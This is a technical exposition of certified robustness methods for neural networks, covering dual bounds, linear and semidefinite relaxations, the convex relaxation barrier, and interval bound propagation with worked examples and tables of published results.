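When $\hat\nu$ is positive, the best choice for the unit on its own is $\nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$, which makes the first and third values equal, and the unit contributes $l\nu$, which is negative. When $\hat\nu$ is negative, any $\nu = \alpha\hat\nu$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 keeps all three values at or above zero, so the unit contributes zero.

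The input contributes the minimum of $-\hat\nu_1^\top z_1$ over the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Adding everything up gives the bound:

$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; \hat\nu_1^\top x \;-\; \epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable}} l \max(\nu, 0).$$

Computing the multipliers is almost the same as backpropagation, which also starts from the output and multiplies by $W_i^\top$ at each layer, then by 1 for every active ReLU and 0 for every inactive one. The dual pass differs only at unstable units, where it multiplies by $u/(u-l)$ or $\alpha$. If no unit is unstable, $-\hat\nu_1$ is the gradient of the margin, and $J$ reduces to the formula for a linear classifier, $m(x) - \epsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$.

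In the example, $\nu_3 = -1$, so $\hat\nu_2 = (1, 1)$. Both units are unstable with $u/(u-l) = \tfrac12$, which gives $\nu_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$, so $\hat\nu_1 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$. The bound is $1.5 - 0 - 0 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0.5$. For the faulty network with $w_1 = 2$, the same steps give a bound of $-0.5$, and its slope is $-1$ in $w_1$ and $0$ in $w_2$.

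### Limits for the inner layers, and training

The derivation took $l$ and $u$ as given. In the first hidden layer, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has exact limits $w \cdot x + b \pm \epsilon\|w\|_1$. In later layers, a unit's input is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, just as the margin is, so the same dual pass applies. Starting the pass from the unit's weights gives the lower limit, and starting it from their negatives gives the upper limit. The limits are computed one layer at a time because each layer's limits depend on those of the layers before it.

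Wong and Kolter also fix $\alpha$ at $u/(u-l)$, so that both signs of $\hat\nu$ get the same factor. The backward pass is then linear, and one matrix computation handles all the units of a layer together. This is still the most computationally demanding part of the method, because it needs the equivalent of one pass for each input coordinate and one for each unstable unit. They consider this infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

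The calculation uses only matrix products, divisions, maxima and absolute values, so standard software can differentiate it with respect to the weights, including their effect on $l$ and $u$. Putting $J$ for each rival class into the cross-entropy gives the certified loss. Some runs on MNIST failed to converge at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but they all converged when training started at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and raised $\epsilon$ in even steps over the first 50 of 100 epochs.

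These were among the first certified results for deep networks. The networks had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

| Data set and $\epsilon$ | Training | Error, clean images | Error under PGD | Certified upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
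| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For SVHN, the paper's text gives 42.09%, but its table gives 40.67%. The bound certified no images on the standard networks. After certified training, it came within three percentage points of the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the error on clean Fashion-MNIST images more than doubled.

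The weights of the trained MNIST network had adapted to the bound. Its convolutional filters were sparse, some of them entirely zero, which Wong and Kolter attribute to the $\ell_1$ term in $J$. Few units in any of the three hidden layers were unstable, and each unit that becomes stable removes a triangle and its slack. Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly for this network and found that the dual bound was very close to the optimum, much closer than for random or standard networks.

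They also compared their bound with plain interval bounds. In one random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, the true range of an output was 1.81 to 1.85. Interval bounds gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47, while the convex outer bound followed the true range closely.

### Backsubstitution

Several groups arrived at the same bounds without using duality. They replaced the triangle with one line above each unstable unit and one below it. The upper line is the chord, and the lower line can be $z \ge \alpha \hat z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since every such line lies on or below ReLU.

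Now start from the margin, written as an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where an output has a negative coefficient, replace it with its upper line; where the coefficient is positive, use the lower line. Either replacement can only lower the expression. The result is an affine function of that layer's inputs, and substituting $\hat z = Wz + b$ turns it into an affine function of the outputs one layer earlier. Repeat this until only the network's input is left:

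$$m(x') \ge A x' + B \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in the perturbation set.}$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over an $\ell_p$ ball is $Ax + B - \epsilon\|A\|_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This procedure is called backsubstitution. Its advantage over interval bounds is that it substitutes numbers only at the end. In the example, substituting the chords for $a_1$ and $a_2$ turns $1.5 - a_1 - a_2$ into $1.5 - \frac{1+x}{2} - \frac{1-x}{2}$, and $x$ cancels before the minimization over $x$.

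The coefficients in this procedure are the dual multipliers with the opposite sign, and both calculations apply the same sign test at each unit. With the same $\alpha$ values and limits, they return the same number. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method both fix $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the lower line parallel to the chord. DeepZ uses the same two lines, so all three methods give the same bounds. The region between the lines is a parallelogram, which a zonotope can represent exactly, so DeepZ can carry the bound forward through the network instead of backward. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) describes Fast-Lin as a convex outer bound on the values of each layer.

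Weng and colleagues report that Fast-Lin was at least a hundred times faster than methods that solve linear programs, with bounds of similar quality. Fast-Lin must bound every hidden layer before it can bound the output, and each set of bounds requires a pass back to the input, so its running time is quadratic in the number of layers.

CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel, as does DeepPoly, from the abstract interpretation tradition. Both set the lower line separately for each unit to keep the error small. The area between ReLU and the line $\alpha\hat z$ is $\alpha l^2/2$ to the left of zero and $(1-\alpha)u^2/2$ to the right. The sum is linear in $\alpha$, so it is smallest at one of the ends, which gives the rule $\alpha = 1$ if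 $u > -l$ and $\alpha = 0$ if $u < -l$. The slope therefore jumps when $u$ passes $-l$, which can make the bound discontinuous in the weights.

If the margin is $0.5 + z$, where $z$ is the output of one unstable unit, its true minimum is 0.5. With input limits of −1 and 0.5, the parallel line has slope 1/3 and gives a bound of about 0.17, while CROWN's flat line gives 0.5. With limits of −0.5 and 1, the parallel line again gives about 0.17, but CROWN's line has slope 1 and gives 0. Choosing the smallest area is sensible on average, but it does not guarantee the best bound for a particular margin. The triangle gives 0.5 in both cases because it includes both lower sides.

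In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the adaptive rule raised the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin. Certification took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. CROWN also handles activations other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, because it requires only a line above the function and a line below it. For these smooth functions, the lines are tangents and chords.

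### How good a triangle bound can be

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) put the many such methods that existed by then in one framework. The framework replaces each equation $z = \sigma(\hat z)$, for an activation function $\sigma$, with the condition that $z$ lies between a convex function below $\sigma$ and a concave function above it. The tightest such pair encloses the convex hull of the graph of $\sigma$, which for ReLU is the triangle. The triangle's linear program, with the best limits that the same relaxation can give, is therefore at least as tight as every method in the framework, whatever lines or multipliers that method uses.

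Their first theorem shows that the best dual bound for the relaxed problem equals the minimum of the relaxation, provided that the perturbation set is convex and the two bounding functions have finite Lipschitz constants between the limits. The chord and the two lower sides of the triangle satisfy the condition on the bounding functions. A second theorem shows that the dual of the original problem, with ReLU left in place, has the same optimum. Dvijotham and colleagues had used this dual in 2018. Weak duality holds for it too, but it gives no tighter bound even though it starts from the exact constraints. The second theorem requires that no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input, which is true of any activation applied coordinate by coordinate.

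This follows from the derivation above. Once the multipliers have separated the units, each unit contributes the minimum of a linear function over its graph, and replacing the graph with its convex hull, here the triangle, does not change that minimum.

This common limit is the convex relaxation barrier. To measure it, Salman and colleagues solved the tightest linear program exactly. This required solving two linear programs for nearly every neuron on every image, one for the neuron's lower bound and one for its upper bound. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran a mixed-integer solver for up to an hour per problem. This solver is exact because it gives each unstable unit a variable that must be 0 or 1. The table shows some of the results for MNIST, on networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Every column after the radius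 gives robust error, and a range means that the exact solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Exact solver | Upper limit, best triangle bound | Upper limit, Wong–Kolter dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified (Wong–Kolter) | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
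| Certified (Wong–Kolter) | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bound improved on the fast dual by about 10 points but still left a gap of at least 27 points. Most of the looseness therefore comes from the triangle relaxation itself, and better multipliers cannot remove it. For the certified networks, the fast dual was within 4 points of the exact answer at $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the best triangle bound was almost exact, although the network misclassified 39% of the clean images.

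They also compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for standard and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times the certified radius for certified networks. These figures come from only ten images, and PGD may overestimate the true radius.

The barrier applies to interval bounds, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly, and the Wong–Kolter dual. It does not apply to exact solvers, methods that split the perturbation set, semidefinite relaxations, bounds on the Lipschitz constant, or randomised smoothing. Salman and colleagues note that it does not limit training either, since some training method could still produce networks on which these relaxations are accurate. They cite the success of interval bound propagation as an example.

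### Ways past the barrier

The running example has only one input and is too simple to show any looseness. Consider instead a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

$$m(x_1, x_2) = 2.5 - a_1 - a_2, \qquad a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The sum $a_1 + a_2$ is the largest of $0$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1$, so it never exceeds 2, and the exact worst-case margin is 0.5. The inputs to both units lie between −2 and 2. Their chords are $a_1 \le (x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$ and $a_2 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$, and the right-hand sides add up to $x_1 + 2$, which can reach 3. The triangle relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin and fails to certify a robust input. At $x = (1, 0)$, for instance, both units return 1, but the triangles allow 1.5 for each.

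A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that involve several units together. In this example, $a_1 + a_2$ equals $x_1 + 1$ at the four corners of the input square. Since the sum is a convex function of the input, $a_1 + a_2 \le x_1 + 1$ everywhere in the square. This one constraint is enough to give the exact margin of 0.5. In a large network, the difficulty is deciding which groups of units to treat jointly, because the number of possible groups and constraints grows very fast.

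*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that a relaxation can also pass the barrier while treating one unit at a time. The triangle uses only a unit's total input $\hat z$, whereas the tighter relaxation encloses the unit as a function of all its separate inputs. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $a_1$ is at most $1 + x_2$, and similarly $a_2$ is at most $1 - x_2$. The sum is therefore at most 2, which is again exact, although each inequality involves only one unit. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the method adds them only as needed. A fast version, which propagates bounds and solves no linear program, certified more than the best possible triangle bound did on benchmark networks.

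The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues includes products of neuron values as variables. It describes ReLU by $z \ge 0$, $z \ge \hat z$ and $z^2 = z\hat z$, which together force $z$ to be the larger of 0 and $\hat z$. Besides these constraints, it only requires the matrix of products to be positive semidefinite, not rank one. The entries of such a matrix are inner products between vectors, so in effect every quantity in the network may be a vector instead of a number. A unit vector $\mathbf{e}$ represents the constant 1, and bold letters denote the vectors for the inputs and outputs. The value of a quantity is the inner product of its vector with $\mathbf{e}$, and $x_i^2 \le 1$ means that $\mathbf{x}_i$ has length at most 1.

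The condition $|\mathbf{a}_1|^2 = \mathbf{a}_1 \cdot (\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2)$ places $\mathbf{a}_1$ on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2$. Its value is therefore at most half of $\mathbf{e}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2) + |\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2|$. Adding the same limit for $\mathbf{a}_2$ gives

$$\mathbf{e}\cdot(\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2) \;\le\; \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}_1 + \tfrac12\big(|\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2| + |\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2|\big) \;\le\; 1 + \sqrt2.$$

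The last step holds because the squares of the two lengths sum to $2|\mathbf{x}_1|^2 + 2|\mathbf{x}_2|^2 \le 4$. The bound on the margin is $2.5 - 2.41 \approx 0.09$, which is not exact but certifies the input. The products force both units to use the same two inputs, a constraint that the separate triangles lose.

The table below lists these relaxations in Li and colleagues' order of tightness. The computational requirements and data sets in it also come from them. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

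| Relaxation | Bound in the two-input example (exact: 0.5) | Cost for $L$ layers of $w$ units | Largest data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line above, one below | −0.5 | $O(Lw^3)$ | Tiny ImageNet |
| Triangle, linear program | −0.5 | polynomial | CIFAR-10 |
| Semidefinite | 0.09 | polynomial | CIFAR-10 |
| Multi-neuron | 0.5 | $O(Lw^3)$ to $O(2^{Lw})$ | CIFAR-10 |

The order tends to hold, but not for every network. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one, for example when a layer has only one neuron.

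### Training against a semidefinite certificate

The certificate that Raghunathan and colleagues trained against, in the other of their two 2018 papers, relaxes the network's slopes instead of its neuron values. For one hidden layer with input weights $W$ and output weights $v$, the gradient of the margin is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$, where $s$ lists the slopes of the hidden units. Moving at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate changes the margin by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of this gradient. Finding which slopes can occur together is hard, so they allow any slopes between 0 and 1:

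$$m(x') \ge m(x) - \epsilon K, \qquad K = \max_{s \in [0,1]^h,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

Here $t$ is used to write the $\ell_1$ norm as a maximum. Computing $K$ is still difficult and resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them. Goemans and Williamson found a good semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT in 1995. The same step works here and replaces $K$ with a quarter of the maximum of $\langle M, P\rangle$, the sum of the entrywise products of $M$ and $P$. The matrix $M$ depends only on the weights, and $P$ ranges over positive semidefinite matrices with diagonal entries of at most 1.

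Training uses the dual. Let $D$ be the number of rows of $M$, and let $\lambda^+$ denote the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, or 0 if all are negative. Then for any vector $c$,

$$\langle M, P \rangle = \langle M - \mathrm{diag}(c), P\rangle + \sum_j c_j P_{jj} \;\le\; D\,\lambda^+\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_j \max(c_j, 0).$$

The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of $P$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most $D$. The vector $c$ is unconstrained, so it stays feasible as the weights change. Raghunathan and colleagues added the right-hand side to the ordinary loss as a penalty and updated $c$ together with the weights. The gradient requires only the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, which standard iterative methods find quickly. The value of the penalty gives the certificate without further optimisation.

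Because $M$ does not depend on $x$, each pair of classes has one $K$ for the whole data set. Training therefore takes little compute, but $K$ is no smaller for inputs with few unstable units. In the running example, the relaxed $K$ is 1 and the certificate is 0.5, which is exact. In the two-input example, the certificate is 0.09, the same as with the other semidefinite relaxation. The MNIST network with the certified limit of 35% misclassified 4.2% of clean images. Wong and Kolter got their much lower limit with a larger, convolutional network. With networks as small as those of Raghunathan's group, they got lower certified error but higher clean error, and they suggested combining the two bounds.

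### Doubly non-negative matrices

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, August 2026) tightens the semidefinite relaxation further, building on 2022 work by Brown and colleagues. Its relaxation splits each unit's input into its positive part, $z$, and its negative part, $z - \hat z$. Both are non-negative, and for ReLU their product is zero. Products of non-negative numbers are also non-negative, but the usual semidefinite relaxation does not require this of its matrix entries. Brown and colleagues found that dropping this requirement produced relative errors between $10^2$ and $10^4$ on a small network.

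They also proved that the relaxation is exact if the matrix is completely positive, which means that it equals $BB^\top$ for some $B$ with no negative entries. However, testing whether a matrix has this property is NP-hard. A doubly non-negative matrix meets two weaker conditions, which are that it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Requiring these conditions instead gives a bound between the semidefinite bound and the exact answer. For the pair of units in the two-input example above, Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting feasible set is strictly smaller than that of the semidefinite relaxation.

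Writing the matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns, makes the number of variables grow linearly with the number of neurons instead of quadratically. But the problem is then no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum that lies above the true minimum and is therefore not a valid bound. A further step searches for dual multipliers that prove the solution globally optimal. At present, that search is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method as a whole does not yet scale.

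The test networks were tiny, with two inputs, random weights between −1 and 1, and either one hidden layer (10 units in the basic case) or several hidden layers of 4 units each. With 100 random networks per architecture, the doubly non-negative relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two cases, while the semidefinite bound loosened as the networks grew. The two-column method found the global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. In a separate timing test with all weights equal to 1, the direct solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 units. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is often exact for larger networks with trained weights.

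## Interval bound propagation and when it is exact

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit, and computes them from the limits of the previous layer alone. These limits are usually far too loose to certify anything about an ordinary network, but they can be almost exact for a network that was trained with them.

### The interval rules

Let $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ be the lower and upper limits of the inputs to an affine layer $y = Wz + b$. An output is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the rule in this form:

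$$\underline y = W^+ \underline z + W^- \overline z + b, \qquad \overline y = W^+ \overline z + W^- \underline z + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the inputs really range over a whole box, these limits are exact for each output taken by itself. For an increasing activation function, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, the new limits are the function's values at the old ones.

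The affine rule takes four matrix products. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, reduce this to two by describing each interval by its centre $\mu$ and radius $r$:

$$\mu \mapsto W\mu + b, \qquad r \mapsto |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The whole calculation takes about as much computing as two forward passes, with no pass back to the input for each layer. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

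At the last layer, bounding the margin directly is better than bounding the two scores and subtracting. If $v_y$ and $v_j$ are the rows of weights for the correct and the rival class, the margin is an affine function with weights $v_y - v_j$, so its radius is $|v_y - v_j|\,r$. Bounding the scores separately gives $(|v_y| + |v_j|)\,r$, which is never smaller. In the running example, the margin $1.5 - a_1 - a_2$ could come from the scores $f_A = 1.5 + a_1$ and $f_B = 2a_1 + a_2$. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ between 0 and 1, $f_A$ is at least 1.5 and $f_B$ is at most 3. Subtracting these bounds gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin, but this uses $a_1 = 0$ in $f_A$ and $a_1 = 1$ in $f_B$. Bounding the difference directly gives −0.5.

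Gowal and colleagues found that this change improved results slightly but consistently, especially in networks with limited capacity. Kaulen and colleagues include it in their definition of IBP, which they describe as a way to get sound lower bounds on the score differences.

### The gap in the example

In the running example, these rules allow every pair of neuron values in the unit square, so IBP returns the square's bound. For non-negative weights, this bound and the exact worst-case margin are

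$$\underline m = 1.5 - (w_1 + w_2), \qquad m^* = 1.5 - \max(w_1, w_2).$$

With both weights equal to 1, they are −0.5 and 0.5. The gap is the smaller weight, so it vanishes only when one of the weights is zero, which switches off one of the two paths from the input to the margin. (If negative weights are allowed, one negative weight also closes the gap. Its path can only raise the margin, so the worst case for that path is $a = 0$, which already holds when the other unit is at its maximum.)

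The triangle relaxation bounds an unstable unit's output in terms of its input, whereas IBP encloses the unit in a rectangle, which allows any output from 0 to $u$ whatever the input is. IBP can also be loose when no unit is unstable. If the units are instead $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 + x)$ and $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x)$, and the margin is $4.5 - a_1 - a_2$, then both units are active on the whole interval, their sum is always 4, and the margin is always 0.5. IBP gives each unit the interval from 1 to 3 and returns a bound of $4.5 - 6 = -1.5$, so it fails to certify the input. Every linear relaxation in the previous section is exact on this network because it has no unstable units.

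*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes the looseness to these ignored dependencies and notes that it grows as each layer receives limits that are already too wide. Solving an optimisation problem for each neuron's limits can take the dependencies into account but requires far more computation. CROWN keeps some of the dependencies with less computation than that. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu et al., 2021) proved that CROWN's bounds are always tighter than IBP's if CROWN's lines are chosen appropriately.

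### Training with intervals

Mirman's group had already trained networks with boxes, but Gowal and colleagues report that using IBP naively leads to a difficult optimisation problem and unstable results. They made it work by changing the radius and the loss gradually during training. The radius $\epsilon$ starts at zero, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and rises slowly to its final value. The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary and certified cross-entropy, which starts with all the weight on the ordinary term and ends with half on each. Their ablations showed that the schedule for $\epsilon$ was necessary. Their best MNIST networks for test radii of 0.1 and 0.3 were trained at larger radii, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively.

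To measure certified error, they ran a mixed-integer solver on each image for up to ten minutes. If it timed out, they tried a linear program, and they counted any image still unresolved as an error. The last column of the table gives the certified error, measured the same way, of networks trained with the extended Wong–Kolter method.

| Data set and $\epsilon$ | Clean error, IBP training | Error under PGD | Certified error, solver | Certified error, IBP alone | Wong–Kolter training, solver |
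|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 3.01% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 26.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 79.21% |

IBP did much better at the larger radii but no better at $2/255$ on CIFAR-10, where an earlier published result for the Wong–Kolter method was lower still, at 46.11%. Some of IBP's advantage may come from network size, since the largest network, with 230,000 hidden units, was too big for the Wong–Kolter method.

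More surprisingly, the fourth and fifth columns are close. At $8/255$, IBP alone certified almost every image that the solver certified, although the solver is much more precise. Training had adapted the networks to the bound. It had done so less at $2/255$, where the two columns differ by about six percentage points.

Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At $\epsilon = 1/255$ its certified error was 93.87%, lower than the 99.9% error of a constant classifier on the 1,000 classes. However, the network misclassified 84.04% of clean images. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

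### Propagation tightness

To study how a network adapts, one needs a measure of how loose IBP is on it. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare two boxes around the network's outputs. The optimal box is the smallest that contains every reachable output. The layer-wise box is the one that IBP returns. Propagation tightness is the ratio of their widths, taken separately for each output:

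$$\tau = \frac{\overline z^* - \underline z^*}{\overline z^\dagger - \underline z^\dagger},$$

where a star denotes the optimal box and a dagger the layer-wise one. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. If the output is a margin, the lower end of the optimal box is the exact worst-case margin, so at $\tau = 1$ IBP gives the exact answer.

The optimal box is intractable for ReLU networks in general, so Mao and colleagues proved most of their theorems for deep linear networks. These have several weight matrices in a row and no activation functions. As functions they are no richer than a single matrix, but IBP still treats them one layer at a time. Both boxes have the same centre, and their radii are

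$$r^* = \big|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon, \qquad r^\dagger = \big|W^{(L)}\big| \cdots \big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a vector with the radius of each input coordinate. The two formulas differ only in where the absolute values are taken. In the first, positive and negative terms can cancel when the matrices are multiplied. In the second, the signs are gone before the multiplication.

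Take the matrix

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose square is the identity. A linear network with two layers $H$ returns its input unchanged, so the exact radius stays at $\epsilon$. IBP multiplies the radius by $\sqrt2$ in each layer and ends with $2\epsilon$, so $\tau = 1/2$. With four such layers, $\tau = 1/4$.

For a margin in a linear network, the relaxation gap is $r^\dagger - r^* = (1 - \tau)\,r^\dagger$. A network can therefore have a small gap because its tightness $\tau$ is high or because its interval is narrow. Halving all the weights of a layer halves the gap and leaves $\tau$ unchanged. Shi and colleagues earlier used "tightness" to mean the width of the IBP box, which changes when the weights are scaled.

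For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues define local tightness as the ratio of the rates at which the two boxes start to grow. If no unit's input is exactly zero at $x$, the pattern of active and inactive units stays the same in a small enough box around $x$. Deleting the inactive units then leaves a linear network, to which the formulas above apply. On a small convolutional network trained on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.05$, they compared local tightness with the true ratio, computed by mixed-integer programming. The relative error was at most about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

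Local tightness does not measure the looseness caused by unstable units. This looseness is small when few units are unstable, and the cited figure for typical networks and radii is about 1%. In the running example, however, the looseness is large. At input 0.5, only the first unit is active, so the local tightness is 1. At radius 1 around the same input, the exact margin ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the IBP interval from −0.5 to 1.5, so the true ratio of exact width to IBP width is 0.75.

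### When interval bounds are exact

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if the optimal and layer-wise boxes agree for every input box. In a two-layer linear network, input $j$ influences output $i$ along one path through each hidden unit $k$, with strength $W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}$. The exact radius contains the absolute value of the sum of these strengths, while the IBP radius contains the sum of their absolute values. By the triangle inequality, the two radii are equal for every input box exactly when no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs.

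The version of the example with two active units is linear on its interval, so it shows the condition at work. The path strengths from $x$ to the margin are $-w_1$ and $w_2$, and for non-negative weights that are not both zero

$$\tau = \frac{|w_1 - w_2|}{w_1 + w_2}.$$

Equal weights give $\tau = 0$, weights of 2 and 1 give 1/3, and $\tau$ reaches 1 only when one weight is zero.

Making all weights non-negative satisfies the condition but restricts the network severely. Mao and colleagues show that the condition is restrictive even when weights can be negative. If the bounds are exact, then for any two inputs and two outputs connected by paths whose weights are all nonzero, the product of the four corresponding entries of $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ must be positive. This is because each entry has the same sign as the product of the weights on its path through any one hidden unit $k$. Multiplying these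 four products together uses each of the four weights involved twice, which gives a positive square.

Three of the four signs therefore determine the last one. If a $d \times d$ matrix and its two factors have no zero entries, the signs in one row and one column fix all the others. Only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs are free, or 19 out of 100 for $d = 10$. Every input coordinate must then raise and lower the outputs in the same pattern, or in the exact reverse of it. A network with ten classes can hardly work this way, because a pixel that separates class 1 from class 2 may do little to separate class 1 from class 3.

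The assumption that all weights are nonzero matters because zero weights can make the bounds exact by removing paths, as in the running example. The matrix $H$ has three positive entries and one negative one, so no two-layer network with all weights nonzero can compute it with exact interval bounds. But if the first layer is $H$ and the second is the identity matrix, each input reaches each output along a single path and the bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues explain that the conditions get stricter for more than two layers, since more paths must agree in sign.

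These conditions hold for linear networks and, through the local definition, for a ReLU network in a small region where its activation pattern is fixed. They do not limit what ReLU networks can compute overall with nearly exact bounds. Universal approximation theorems address that question.

### Width and depth before training

At the start of training the weights are random, and paths of opposite sign are everywhere. Mao and colleagues calculated the effect for a two-layer linear network with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and hidden width $n$. They took the ratio of the two expected radii, which differs slightly from the expected ratio:

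$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. IBP adds up $n$ absolute values, so its radius grows in proportion to $n$. The true radius comes from a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, and grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. For $n = 500$, the width of the second-to-last layer in CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in this field, the tightness is about 0.056.

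The ratio also falls exponentially with depth. For $L$ layers with a smallest internal width of $n$, it is at most $\tau(n)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$, which is below 0.0002 for six layers of width 500. Shi and colleagues had proposed scaling the initial weights to keep the IBP box the same size from layer to layer, but this does not improve the tightness because neither formula depends on the variance of the weights.

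For two-layer ReLU networks with the same random weights, the local tightness provably approaches $\sqrt2$ times the linear value as the width grows, because about half the units are inactive and only the other half contribute paths. For deeper ReLU networks there are only measurements. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with the CNN7 design, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as in the linear theory. In the random ReLU network on which Wong and Kolter compared their bounds with intervals, the true output range was only about 0.002 times as wide as the interval range, which is consistent with this trend.

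### Why training raises tightness

The certified loss at radius $\epsilon$, averaged over the data, is $R(\epsilon)$, and $R(0)$ is the ordinary loss. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \big(R(\epsilon) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta \tau \big\rangle \le 0.$$

A small gradient step that lowers the extra loss due to the intervals therefore does not lower the tightness, to first order.

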